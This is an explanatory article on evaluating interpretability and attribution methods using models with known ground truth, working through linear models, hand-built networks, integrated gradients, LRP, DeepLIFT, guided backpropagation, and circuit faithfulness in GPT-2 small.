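# Testing interpretability methods on models whose workings are already known

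## What it means to know the right answer about a model

Interpretability research studies how a trained machine-learning model gets from its input to its output. Training a neural network adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough, but it leaves no record of what each weight is for. Interpretability methods try to recover some of that information. Researchers usually have nothing to check the results against when the model is large, so some test the methods on models whose correct explanation they already know, because the models are very simple or were built to a known design. Examples include linear functions, small networks with weights set by hand, and transformers (the architecture behind current language models) that a compiler has generated from a program. The correct explanation of a model, known independently of the method being tested,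 is called its ground truth.

### What the methods return

One tiny network is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, use it as a worked example. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and computes whether both are true. Two hidden units sit between input and output:

- h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2
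- h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2
- output = h1 + h2 − 1, where a positive number counts as "true"

Only the input (1, 1) gives a positive output, 0.05. The values that h1 and h2 take on a given input are their activations.

An attribution is a score for each input feature, meant to express how much that feature mattered to an output. The simplest is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. For this model, it is 0.5 for x1 and 0.55 for x2, whatever the input. Many other attribution methods measure from a baseline, a reference input that is often all zeros. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output by 1.05, with x1 contributing 0.5 and x2 contributing 0.55. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, x1 scores zero because its value doesn't change. Both scores for x1 are correct, because each measures its contribution relative to a different baseline.

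Other methods look for feature directions, which are directions in the network's activation space that each represent one property of the input. Switching x1 from 0 to 1 shifts the pair (h1, h2) by (0.45, 0.05), so that is the direction for "x1 is true". It is close to the h1 axis but not exactly along it. In a language model, the space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the property might be that the text is in French.

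A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, which explains how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit it describes has 26 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

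To find or check a circuit, researchers interfere with the network. In ablation, they replace a component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input to see what changes. In the small network, setting h1 to zero on the input (1, 1) lowers the output from 0.05 to −0.45, which changes the answer to false. Zero is an arbitrary choice. Wang and colleagues note that later components may depend on a unit's average activation as a constant offset, and they found zero ablation noisy in practice, so they used averages instead.

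An interchange intervention is an ablation that replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a chosen second input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that it is also called activation patching and resampling ablation. To test the claim that h1 stores x1 and h2 stores x2, we can run the network on (0, 1) but give h1 the value it had on (1, 0), which is 0.45. If the claim were right, the network would treat both inputs as true. Instead, the output is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, which counts as false. The sum falls short because the swap removes the contributions of the two cross-weights of 0.05. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, giving an accuracy of 81.25%, even though the network answers all four ordinary inputs correctly.

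Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside it is ablated. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small's performance as its raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one, which averaged 3.56. When they ablated every attention head outside the 26-head circuit and left the model's other types of component intact, the average differed from the full model's by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

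### Why a plausible result is weak evidence

A heat map that highlights the bird in a photograph can look right even if the network didn't use the bird, because a person would have used it. Leavitt (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too heavily on this sort of intuition, and that in some cases the result had been illusory progress. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They write that studies often demonstrate how understandable an explanation is and pay less attention to whether it matches the mechanism, which "rewards explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful".

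The most direct evidence comes from networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard analysis, found apparently significant brain activity. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised. Using the activations on 300 film-review sentences, an uncorrected correlation analysis found components apparently linked to whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier predicted the sentiment with some success. The standard statistical correction for running many tests at once removes the spurious correlations. It helps less when an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than the same method finds in a random network. The paper collects reports of the same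 failure for attributions, sparse autoencoders (small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions) and circuits.

A proposed circuit can score well and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues assembled a naive circuit that left out several groups of heads, and its score differed from the full model's by only 0.1, so it too counted as faithful. To illustrate the problem, they imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers "yes" if either does. Either circuit alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but an account that describes only one leaves out half the mechanism. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When they ablated all the heads that copy the name to the output, performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

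The score also depends on how it is measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-ran the evaluation of this circuit and found systematically lower faithfulness when ablated activations were replaced with activations from other inputs rather than with averages. When the ablation targeted individual connections at specific word positions, the median score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit scored higher than the full model. Attribution research has a similar problem. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) cite a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics, and they warn that explanations with similar scores can contradict each other.

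### Two things "ground truth" can mean

Knowing the right answer would settle such disputes, but "the right answer" can mean two things. It can mean which inputs in the data carry information about the target (the quantity to predict), or which inputs or components the model uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues draw this distinction explicitly and adopt the second meaning, so a correct explanation must identify whatever drives the prediction, even if that is a spurious correlation.

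In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give an example in which the two answers disagree. They trained a linear model on US health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model received age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Changing BMI therefore cannot alter a prediction, so the correct score for the model is zero. But BMI is correlated with the model's inputs, so it carries information about them and about the prediction.

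Chen and colleagues computed attributions with Shapley values, a rule from game theory that reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one shifts the expected output, and averages over every possible order. The result depends on what one assumes about the features not yet revealed. BMI gets no credit if they are assumed to vary independently of the revealed ones, but it gets some if they are assumed to follow the correlations in the data. For example, suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, which is an exact copy of x1 in the data. Under the independence assumption, x1 gets all the credit. Under the correlated one, whichever feature is revealed first determines the output and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit when the two orders are averaged.

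Chen and colleagues defend both versions, for different uses. An applicant whom a bank has refused a loan needs to know what would change the bank's model. On data from a lending site, changing the features picked out by the independent version cut the predicted risk of default far more than changing those picked out by the correlated version. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares about the biology rather than the model. In a simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the correlated version recovered more of them from a sparse linear model. Sometimes the user has only data and predictions and cannot query the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a method for such cases, where only the data can be explained. The two answers can also differ in the opposite direction, since a model may rely on a suppressor variable, an input with no statistical link to the target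 that helps by cancelling noise in another input.

A network may not learn the rule used to generate its training data. This undermines a popular shortcut for testing interpretability methods, which is to check their attributions against that rule. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label, but their network reached 100% accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge. An attribution that correctly gave the centre no credit would fail a test based on the design of the data. Rahnama (2023) points out in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that when an explanation and the rule disagree, nobody can tell whether the method erred or the network learned something else.

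*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) proposes altering the data until a model needs one particular feature to be accurate. In its medical example, the experimenter adds so much noise to the labels that the medical features alone cannot give high accuracy, while a timestamp in the image can. Knowing how the data was altered is then enough to know that any highly accurate model uses the timestamp, but not how the model uses it.

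### How firmly each source fixes the answer

Testing an interpretability method requires ground truth about the model. There are several ways to get it, some much more reliable than others.

The right answer is most certain when a function is so simple that a researcher can derive an exact, closed-form formula for what a method returns, without running the method or sampling. For a linear model, the independent version of the Shapley value for a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. But even complete knowledge of a model doesn't settle what the attribution ought to be. Rahnama describes one benchmark that takes the weights of a linear classifier as the correct scores and another proposal that takes each weight times its input. For the function 2·x0 − x1 at the input (1, 3), the weights are 2 and −1, which makes x0 the more important feature, while the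 products are 2 and −3, which makes x1 more important.

The next best option is a network whose weights somebody chose, either by hand or with a compiler that translates a program into transformer weights. Zhang and colleagues chose weights by hand after their trained network proved inadequate. Their image classifier counts pixels of certain colours and picks the most common colour. One component detects a whole number N using only ReLU units, which pass positive values and turn negative ones into zero. It tests whether the input exceeds N − 1 and whether it exceeds N, then subtracts the second result from the first, which gives 1 only when the input is N. Three of these detectors, one each for red, green and blue, recognise a colour, so every pixel of a target colour contributes equally by construction. Such a network is less realistic, since training might never produce its weights.

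**Training to match a program.** Geiger and colleagues start with a program and train a network to match it using interchange interventions. They penalise the network whenever a swap inside it gives a different result from the matching swap inside the program. In the two-input network above, one training step raised the accuracy from 81.25% to 100%. If the training loss reaches zero, the program provably describes the network at that level of detail. In larger networks the loss seldom reaches zero, and testers sample pairs of inputs because there are too many to try them all, so the ground truth is a measured fit, though usually a very good one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a high score for one explanation does not rule out a high score for an incompatible one.

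**Synthetic activations.** An experimenter can also create activations without a model by choosing feature directions, deciding which are present in each sample and how strongly, and adding them up. The directions are known as exactly as those in a compiled model, but they rank lower because no model computes with them. A method that recovers them has found what is in the data, but the test can't show whether the method can identify how a model uses such directions.

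The last kind of known model is a network that was trained normally and reverse engineered afterward. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo a fixed number using a Fourier transform, a strategy its investigators understood only in retrospect. Such a network is the most natural kind of test model, but its ground truth is the least secure, because the explanation itself came from interpretability methods. Such an explanation can miss a lot, as the GPT-2 circuit shows. Wang and colleagues ablated the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and compared the results. When they chose heads at random, the circuit appeared complete. When they searched for the worst choice, they found sets of heads for which the two results differed by as much as 3.09, against a normal score of 3.56.

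### Whether easy models are a fair test

The models for which we know the right answer most firmly are all models that nobody needs a method to explain. Rahnama thinks transparent models give the most reasonable tests of attribution available, but concedes that the methods were developed for black boxes, so accuracy on a transparent model does not straightforwardly carry over to an opaque one. One could also argue that it is unfair to mark a method down for its errors on a weighted sum, because it may rely on approximations that work well only in large, complex networks.

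Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) argue instead, in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, that explanation methods "should work reliably in the limit of simplicity, the linear models". A linear model is a very simple neural network, so a method offered for neural networks in general should work on it too. Zhang and colleagues formalize the same idea by defining a method as faithful for a class of models if its score stays above some threshold on every model in the class. One model below the threshold is therefore enough to refute a claim of faithfulness, but a good score on one model doesn't show that the method will score well on the others.

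This seems right for methods sold as general, including the many that accept any model. The argument is weaker against methods meant for a narrower class of models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), for example, left the attribution method Grad-CAM out of its linear analysis because Grad-CAM is not defined for linear models. For such methods, people can dispute whether a test model belongs to the intended class. Zhang and colleagues tried to address this in advance by making one of their hand-built classifiers resemble an ordinary image network. It has 17 layers, with convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones as usual, and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small standard image network.

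## A linear model: what gradient methods return

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds the results: f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + …, or w·x for short. The running example is f = 3·x1 − 2·x2 at the input (1, 4), where the output is 3 − 8 = −5.

### Four closed forms

The gradient comes first because the other methods build on it. In a linear model, the output changes with each feature at a constant rate equal to that feature's weight, so the gradient at every input is the weight vector w, here (3, −2).

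In image classifiers, the gradient is much less steady. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated sharply when they altered an image too slightly for a person to see. Their remedy, also called SmoothGrad, averages the gradients for many copies of the input, each with random noise added. In a linear model, every copy has the same gradient, w, so the average is also w, however much noise is added. A linear model therefore can't show whether smoothing helps, because it has no fluctuations to remove.

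Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the corresponding feature, which gives wᵢxᵢ, or (3, −8) in the example. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that practitioners regularly inspect the products of coefficients and feature values when they debug a linear model's predictions.

Integrated gradients also needs a baseline, x′. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's difference from the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ. On a linear model, the average gradient for each feature is its weight, wᵢ, so the score is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

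| Method | Formula for f = w·x | Scores for 3·x1 − 2·x2 at (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | wᵢ | 3, −2 |
| SmoothGrad | wᵢ | 3, −2 |
| Gradient times input | wᵢxᵢ | 3, −8 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) | 3, −8 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) | 0, −6 |

For a linear model, the gradient and SmoothGrad return the same scores for every input. The scores from gradient times input and integrated gradients depend on the input, which reverses the ranking of the two features in Rahnama's example.

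Both rankings are correct. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with a model of two investments, in which the capital after ten years is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar needs the gradient, which favours the second investment by almost ten to one. But if the investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and each input multiplied by its gradient a global one, and argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want the global kind.

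However, multiplying by the input always gives pixels with the value 0 a score of zero. If black pixels have that value, the map for a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. Smilkov and colleagues give this example and add that a sharp edge in the image can appear in the product even when the gradient has no edge there.

With a zero baseline, integrated gradients differs from gradient times input only when the gradient changes between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-ReLU network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both give x no credit for the output of 1. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient between 0 and 2, which is one half, by the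 distance of 2, giving x the full credit of 1.

Using a straight path also makes no difference on a linear model, because the gradient is constant and every path from baseline to input gives wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). On other functions, the path can matter. For min(x1, x2), with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x1. Shapley values average over the orders in which the features can be switched from baseline to input, and give each feature a half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

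### Two misprinted formulas

Integrated gradients provably satisfies completeness, so completeness is a quick check on any formula for the method. With a zero baseline, the scores in the example must add up to f(1, 4) − f(0, 0) = −5, and the scores 3 and −8 do. Two published formulas fail this check.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* gives wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/2 for the linear case, which makes the scores 1.5 and −4 and their sum −2.5. The extra factor of one half probably comes from the notation. In the definition, ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x means the gradient of f at a point some fraction α of the way along the line. Differentiating the whole expression with respect to x instead adds a factor of α by the chain rule, and the average of α between 0 and 1 is one half. The printed derivation has this extra α inside the integral. The error halves every score but doesn't change the ranking. It also doesn't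 affect the paper's argument, because the text correctly describes the method as reducing to gradient times input.

The other formula, wᵢ(xᵢ² − x′ᵢ²)/2, appears in an analysis of a linear classifier with a suppressor variable. It gives 1.5 and −16, which add up to −14.5. It comes from integrating wᵢ times the feature's value along the line, instead of wᵢ alone. This error is more serious because it distorts the proportions between features. It even gives a score of zero to a feature that moves from −2 to 2, although the output changes by 4wᵢ. The analysis's conclusion that integrated gradients assigns importance to the suppressor variable still holds, because the correct formula also gives a non-zero score to any feature that has a non-zero weight and a value different from the baseline.

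Passing the check does not prove a formula right, since swapping the two scores to (−8, 3) would leave the sum at −5.

### Random weights and the shape of the input

Suppose the input is an image and the weights are random numbers, as likely to be negative as positive. The gradient then looks like white noise. Gradient times input multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a random number, so black pixels score exactly zero, and a pixel of brightness 0.9 gets a score with, on average, nine times the magnitude of the score for a pixel of brightness 0.1. The result looks like a noisy copy of the image, even though the model has learned nothing.

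*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports an experiment that isolates this effect by leaving out the network. The researchers took photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They multiplied each photograph by two random vectors, which stood in for gradients, and measured how similar the two products were. The photograph dominated both products, even when the random vectors changed drastically. The paper concludes that methods of this family "could conceivably mostly return the input" when the gradients look noisy.

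How similar two such products are depends a good deal on the measure. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that networks with random weights give much the same explanations as trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) objected in their reply, *A Note about*, that the comparison ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels that score zero by construction. In images of handwritten digits, nearly 80% of the pixels are black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives all of them a score of zero in any network. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. Two random positive vectors correlate at more than 0.8 if the same half of their entries are set to zero.

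Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels and multiplied the rest by two different random vectors. The absolute values of the products still correlated at 0.424 on average. The correlation between the scores from a trained network and a randomised one settled at roughly the same level, so multiplication by the image accounts for the similarity that remained after randomisation. With the signs kept, the correlation between trained and randomised networks fell to zero. The scores therefore depend on the weights, but a heat map that shows only their size hides much of that dependence.

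### Two more methods that return the same product

Layer-wise relevance propagation with the epsilon rule (epsilon-LRP) and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule look unlike gradient methods. Both work backwards from the output through the layers. At each unit, epsilon-LRP divides the unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to the unit's total, and a small constant, epsilon, prevents division by a number close to zero. DeepLIFT divides the score in the same way but uses the differences between the network's activations and its activations on a baseline input.

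Ancona and colleagues proved that epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT both equal gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases (constants added to a unit's total), provided that DeepLIFT uses a zero baseline. They first showed that each method computes the gradient backward as usual, but with one substitution. Epsilon-LRP replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with the unit's output divided by its input. DeepLIFT replaces it with the change in output from the baseline divided by the change in input.

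The substitution makes no difference for a ReLU unit. When the total z is positive, the ratio is z/z = 1 and the slope is also 1. When z is negative, both are 0. This equivalence holds for epsilon-LRP even if the network has biases. DeepLIFT requires a network without biases, so that a zero baseline sets every hidden unit to zero and the differences equal the activations.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also belongs to this group. Without biases, scaling the input by a positive factor scales the total at every unit by the same factor, so no unit switches on or off along the line from zero to the input. The gradient is therefore constant along that line, as in a linear model.

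A single bias separates the methods again. Take a network with one unit, ReLU(x − 1), at x = 3, where the output is 2:

- The gradient is 1, so gradient times input gives 3. Epsilon-LRP also gives 3.
- DeepLIFT compares the unit's total of 2 with its total of −1 at the zero baseline. The output has risen by 2 while the total has risen by 3, so the ratio is 2/3 and the score is 3 × 2/3 = 2.
- Integrated gradients finds a gradient of 0 on the first third of the line and 1 on the rest. The average is 2/3, so the score is again 2.

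The output at the baseline is zero, so completeness requires the attributions to sum to 2. Gradient times input and epsilon-LRP give a higher total because they leave out the −1 that the bias contributes.

Other kinds of unit cause larger differences. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its total input is zero, so at an input of 0.01 the ratio of output to input is about 50, while the slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP concentrates the scores on a few features in such networks and fails to give meaningful attributions.

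Because of these equivalences, an experiment that compares epsilon-LRP with gradient times input in a ReLU network tests one method under two names, and agreement between them is no evidence that either is right. On a fully linear model, occlusion gives the same scores too. It sets one feature at a time to zero and records how far the output drops, which is wᵢxᵢ. Ancona and colleagues found that all the methods also returned nearly the same scores on a shallow network they had trained to classify film reviews, which suggests that each word contributed to the output almost independently of its context.

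### The input-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, propose a test that uses two models. The second receives the same data as the first with a constant added to every input, and its adjusted biases cancel the constant exactly. The two models therefore give the same output for every example, and Kindermans and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give the same scores for both.

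Subtracting 1 from both features in the running example turns (1, 4) into (0, 3). The second model is then 3·x1 − 2·x2 + 1, and its output at (0, 3) is −6 + 1 = −5, as before. The gradient is still (3, −2), but gradient times input changes from (3, −8) to (0, −6), so the attribution to x1 is now zero even though the prediction is the same.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on two networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, each with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1 for the first network and from −1 to 0 for the second, and both networks were 98.3% accurate. The raw gradient gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps. Integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline gave identical maps, because black is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second,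 so the baseline shifts with the data. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it was smoothing did.

The result of integrated gradients therefore depends on the choice of baseline. In the two-feature example, a baseline of (0, 0) in the shifted model corresponds to (1, 1) in the original, and the scores of (0, −6) match those the method gives for the original model with that baseline. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness.

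Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, call the corresponding requirement affine scale invariance. If one shifts or rescales a feature and its baseline value in the same way and adjusts the model to compensate, the scores must stay the same. Integrated gradients meets this requirement on a linear model. A shift cancels out of xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and a change of units that doubles this difference also halves the weight.

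Kindermans and colleagues accept that the result depends on the baseline, but they point out that no simple rule for choosing one is safe. When they added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a uniform constant, the black baseline also failed, because a uniformly dark image no longer matched the shifted data. They also calculated the shift that would make gradient times input return chosen scores for a particular image, by dividing those scores by the gradient and then subtracting the image.

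The same trick works on the two-feature model. Shifting the features by 2/3 and −6.5 gives scores of (5, 5) at (1, 4). The input becomes (5/3, −2.5), the products are 5 and 5, and a bias of −15 keeps the output at −5. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn picture of a cat as the target and produced maps that showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. They limited the size of the shift so that the digit remained visible. A person would spot the cat, but the researchers doubt that anyone would notice a similar distortion in a model for audio or text.

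The test is a fair objection to gradient times input, which has no adjustable baseline and so always treats zero as the neutral value, whatever zero means in the data. Against integrated gradients, it shows only that the user has to move the baseline whenever the encoding changes. Passing the test is also weaker evidence for the gradient than it seems, because the test shifts features but never rescales them. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) uses temperature to illustrate affine scale invariance. If a model's output rises by 0.5 per degree Celsius, the gradient is 0.5, but after conversion to Fahrenheit it is about 0.28. With a baseline of 10 °C and an input of 20 °C, integrated gradients gives 5 in either unit.

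The user still has to choose a baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls the average of the data arguably a reasonable choice for linear models. With this baseline, the score for gender, for example, does not depend on which gender is coded as 0. But a person of average height gets a score of zero for height, whatever its weight in the model. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. In the running example, (0, 0) meets that condition and gives scores of 3 and −8. The baseline (2, 3) also meets it, since 6 − 6 = 0, but gives scores of −3 and −2. Both pairs add up to −5, but x1 appears to raise the output with the first baseline and lower it with the second.

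## One-layer image networks: why some attribution maps resemble edge detectors

Attribution maps for image classifiers often trace the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector does. An edge detector marks sudden changes in brightness and needs neither training nor a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* investigates the cause of this resemblance in a convolutional network with a single layer. A linear model can't explain the resemblance, because its gradient is the same for every image.

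### One filter, one ReLU and a sum

The network slides one 3×3 filter, a grid of nine weights, across a greyscale image. At each position, a unit multiplies the nine pixels under the filter by the nine weights, adds the products and applies a ReLU. The network's output is the sum of the ReLU outputs over all positions.

The filter covers each pixel away from the border at nine neighbouring positions, with a different weight each time. The unit at a position is active if its total is positive, and only active units pass on a change in the pixel, each multiplying it by the weight at that position. The gradient at a pixel is therefore the sum of the weights that connect it to active units. Image brightness affects the gradient only by changing which units are active.

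Suppose all three rows of the filter are (−1, 0, 2), and in part of the image every row drops from brightness 5 to brightness 1 at the same column. Each unit's total is then 3 × (2 × right − left), where right and left are the brightnesses one column to either side.

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit's total | 15 | 15 | 15 | −9 | −9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
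| Gradient | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 |

In the uniform areas, both bright and dark, every unit is active and the gradient at each pixel is 3, the sum of all nine weights. At the edge, two columns of units switch off. This removes three weights of −1 from the gradient at each pixel in columns 3 and 4, raising it to 6, and three weights of 2 at each pixel in columns 5 and 6, lowering it to −3. The gradient map is therefore flat except for a stripe along the edge, even though nobody trained the filter to find edges.

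An edge appears in the map only if it switches some units on or off. With this filter, an edge does not appear if its right side is more than half as bright as its left, so the map omits every edge where the image gets brighter from left to right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* suggests that a similar principle may apply to stacked convolutional layers, but does not derive it.

### Two ways to change the backward pass

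Backpropagation computes a gradient by sending a signal backward from the output to the input, one layer at a time. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation also send a signal backward, but they use different rules at each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation passes the signal if the unit was active. DeconvNet passes it only if the signal itself is positive, whether or not the unit was active. Guided backpropagation requires both conditions.

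| Unit's total | Signal from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the one-filter network, the signal from above is always 1 because the output is a plain sum, so guided backpropagation returns the gradient. DeconvNet includes all nine units whether or not they are active, so its map is blank away from the border, with a value of 3 at every pixel. The network shows how outlines can get into a map, but not why guided backpropagation and the gradient behave so differently in larger networks. Showing that requires a layer above the ReLU with both positive and negative weights.

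### How a random network can return its own input

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed a one-layer image network with many filters, in which each unit has a separate weight for each class score. All the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero, so the network has learned nothing about any class. Theorem 1 states that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation still returns approximately the input image, whichever class score it is applied to.

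The argument starts with a single patch of the image, the pixels under the filters at one position:

1. On the way back, each filter adds a copy of its own weights to the patch, multiplied by the signal from the layer above.
2. The condition on the signal, which Nie and colleagues call the backward ReLU, removes the negative signals. Every remaining copy has a positive multiplier.
3. The ordinary ReLU removes the filters that had a negative total on this patch. The remaining filters all point partly in the direction of the patch, if one thinks of filter and patch as lists of numbers. In every other direction they are random.
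4. In the average over many filters, the random parts cancel and the shared part remains, which is a multiple of the patch itself.

Putting the overlapping patches back in place reproduces the image. The choice of class has no effect because the random weights for every class have the same average after step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 are both necessary. The ordinary gradient skips step 2, so positive and negative multipliers cancel and the result is noise. DeconvNet skips step 3, so the filters themselves cancel and the result is also noise, as Theorem 2 states. But DeconvNet behaves more like guided backpropagation if the network has max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small group of units. The largest value usually belongs to an active unit, so the backward signal reaches mostly active units, much as in step 3. The match is imperfect, which Nie and colleagues think may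 explain the odd textures in DeconvNet's maps.

The acknowledgments credit Leon Sixt with pointing out an unspecified error in the proof of Theorem 1. The printed proof still contains a mistake. When the ReLU switches off a filter, the proof removes only the part of the filter that points along the patch, but the whole filter should drop out. The average is the same either way, so the conclusion still holds.

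A more important limitation is that the proof assumes the sum of squared pixel values is the same for every patch. Without that assumption, the formula in the proof scales every patch to the same sum of squares before adding it back. For the two-tone image above with 3×3 patches, the recovered pixel values are 3 in both uniform areas, about 3.9 just on the bright side of the edge and about 1.6 just on the dark side. The difference in brightness between the two areas disappears and the edge remains, so even the recovered image looks somewhat like the output of an edge detector.

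The number of filters needed for a good average grows with the size of the patch, so fewer are needed when local connections limit each unit to a small patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 filters are enough for a 3×3 patch of a colour image. In their experiments, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but only noise from a random network with 4,096 hidden units, each connected to the whole image. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, the fully connected network did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

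The theorem covers only random weights. Nie and colleagues argue that a trained network's filters respond to certain patterns, such as edges, so guided backpropagation returns only the patches that contain those patterns. They tested this on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, by loading the trained weights up to a chosen layer and leaving the rest random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the map. Whether the final, fully connected layers were trained or random made almost no difference.

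They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet barely changed. They attribute this to the units in the first fully connected layer, which have similar weight distributions and so all send back nearly the same map. This argument is weaker than the proof for random networks, since two units can have the same weight distribution and still respond to different things. The experiments are better evidence than this argument that the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps for VGG-16 depend very little on the class.

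### The 2018 tests on trained classifiers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced its one-filter network to help explain results from a much larger one, Inception v3, an image classifier whose top five guesses include the right label for 93.9% of ImageNet test images. In the main test, called cascading randomization, the researchers replaced Inception's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output to the input. At each stage they recomputed the attribution maps and compared them with the originals. A map that stays the same as the learned weights are replaced can't help anyone debug the classifier.

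When the researchers randomized the network's layers, the gradient map changed, and so did the map from GradCAM, which weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradient and sums them into a coarse heat map. The guided backpropagation map did not change, however many layers they randomized, and neither did the map from guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail. In a separate example, they applied guided backpropagation to an X-ray from a competition on estimating children's bone age. The maps from a trained network and a random one were virtually indistinguishable.

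The result for GradCAM depended on how similarity was measured. The researchers used several measures, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. On Inception v3, GradCAM's maps were among those that had changed least by SSIM, along with those from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM.

Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after many stages of randomization. The rank correlation between the old and new scores also stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs, but with the signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. As in the earlier experiment with random vectors, multiplying by the pixel values preserves the outline, while the random gradient scrambles the signs.

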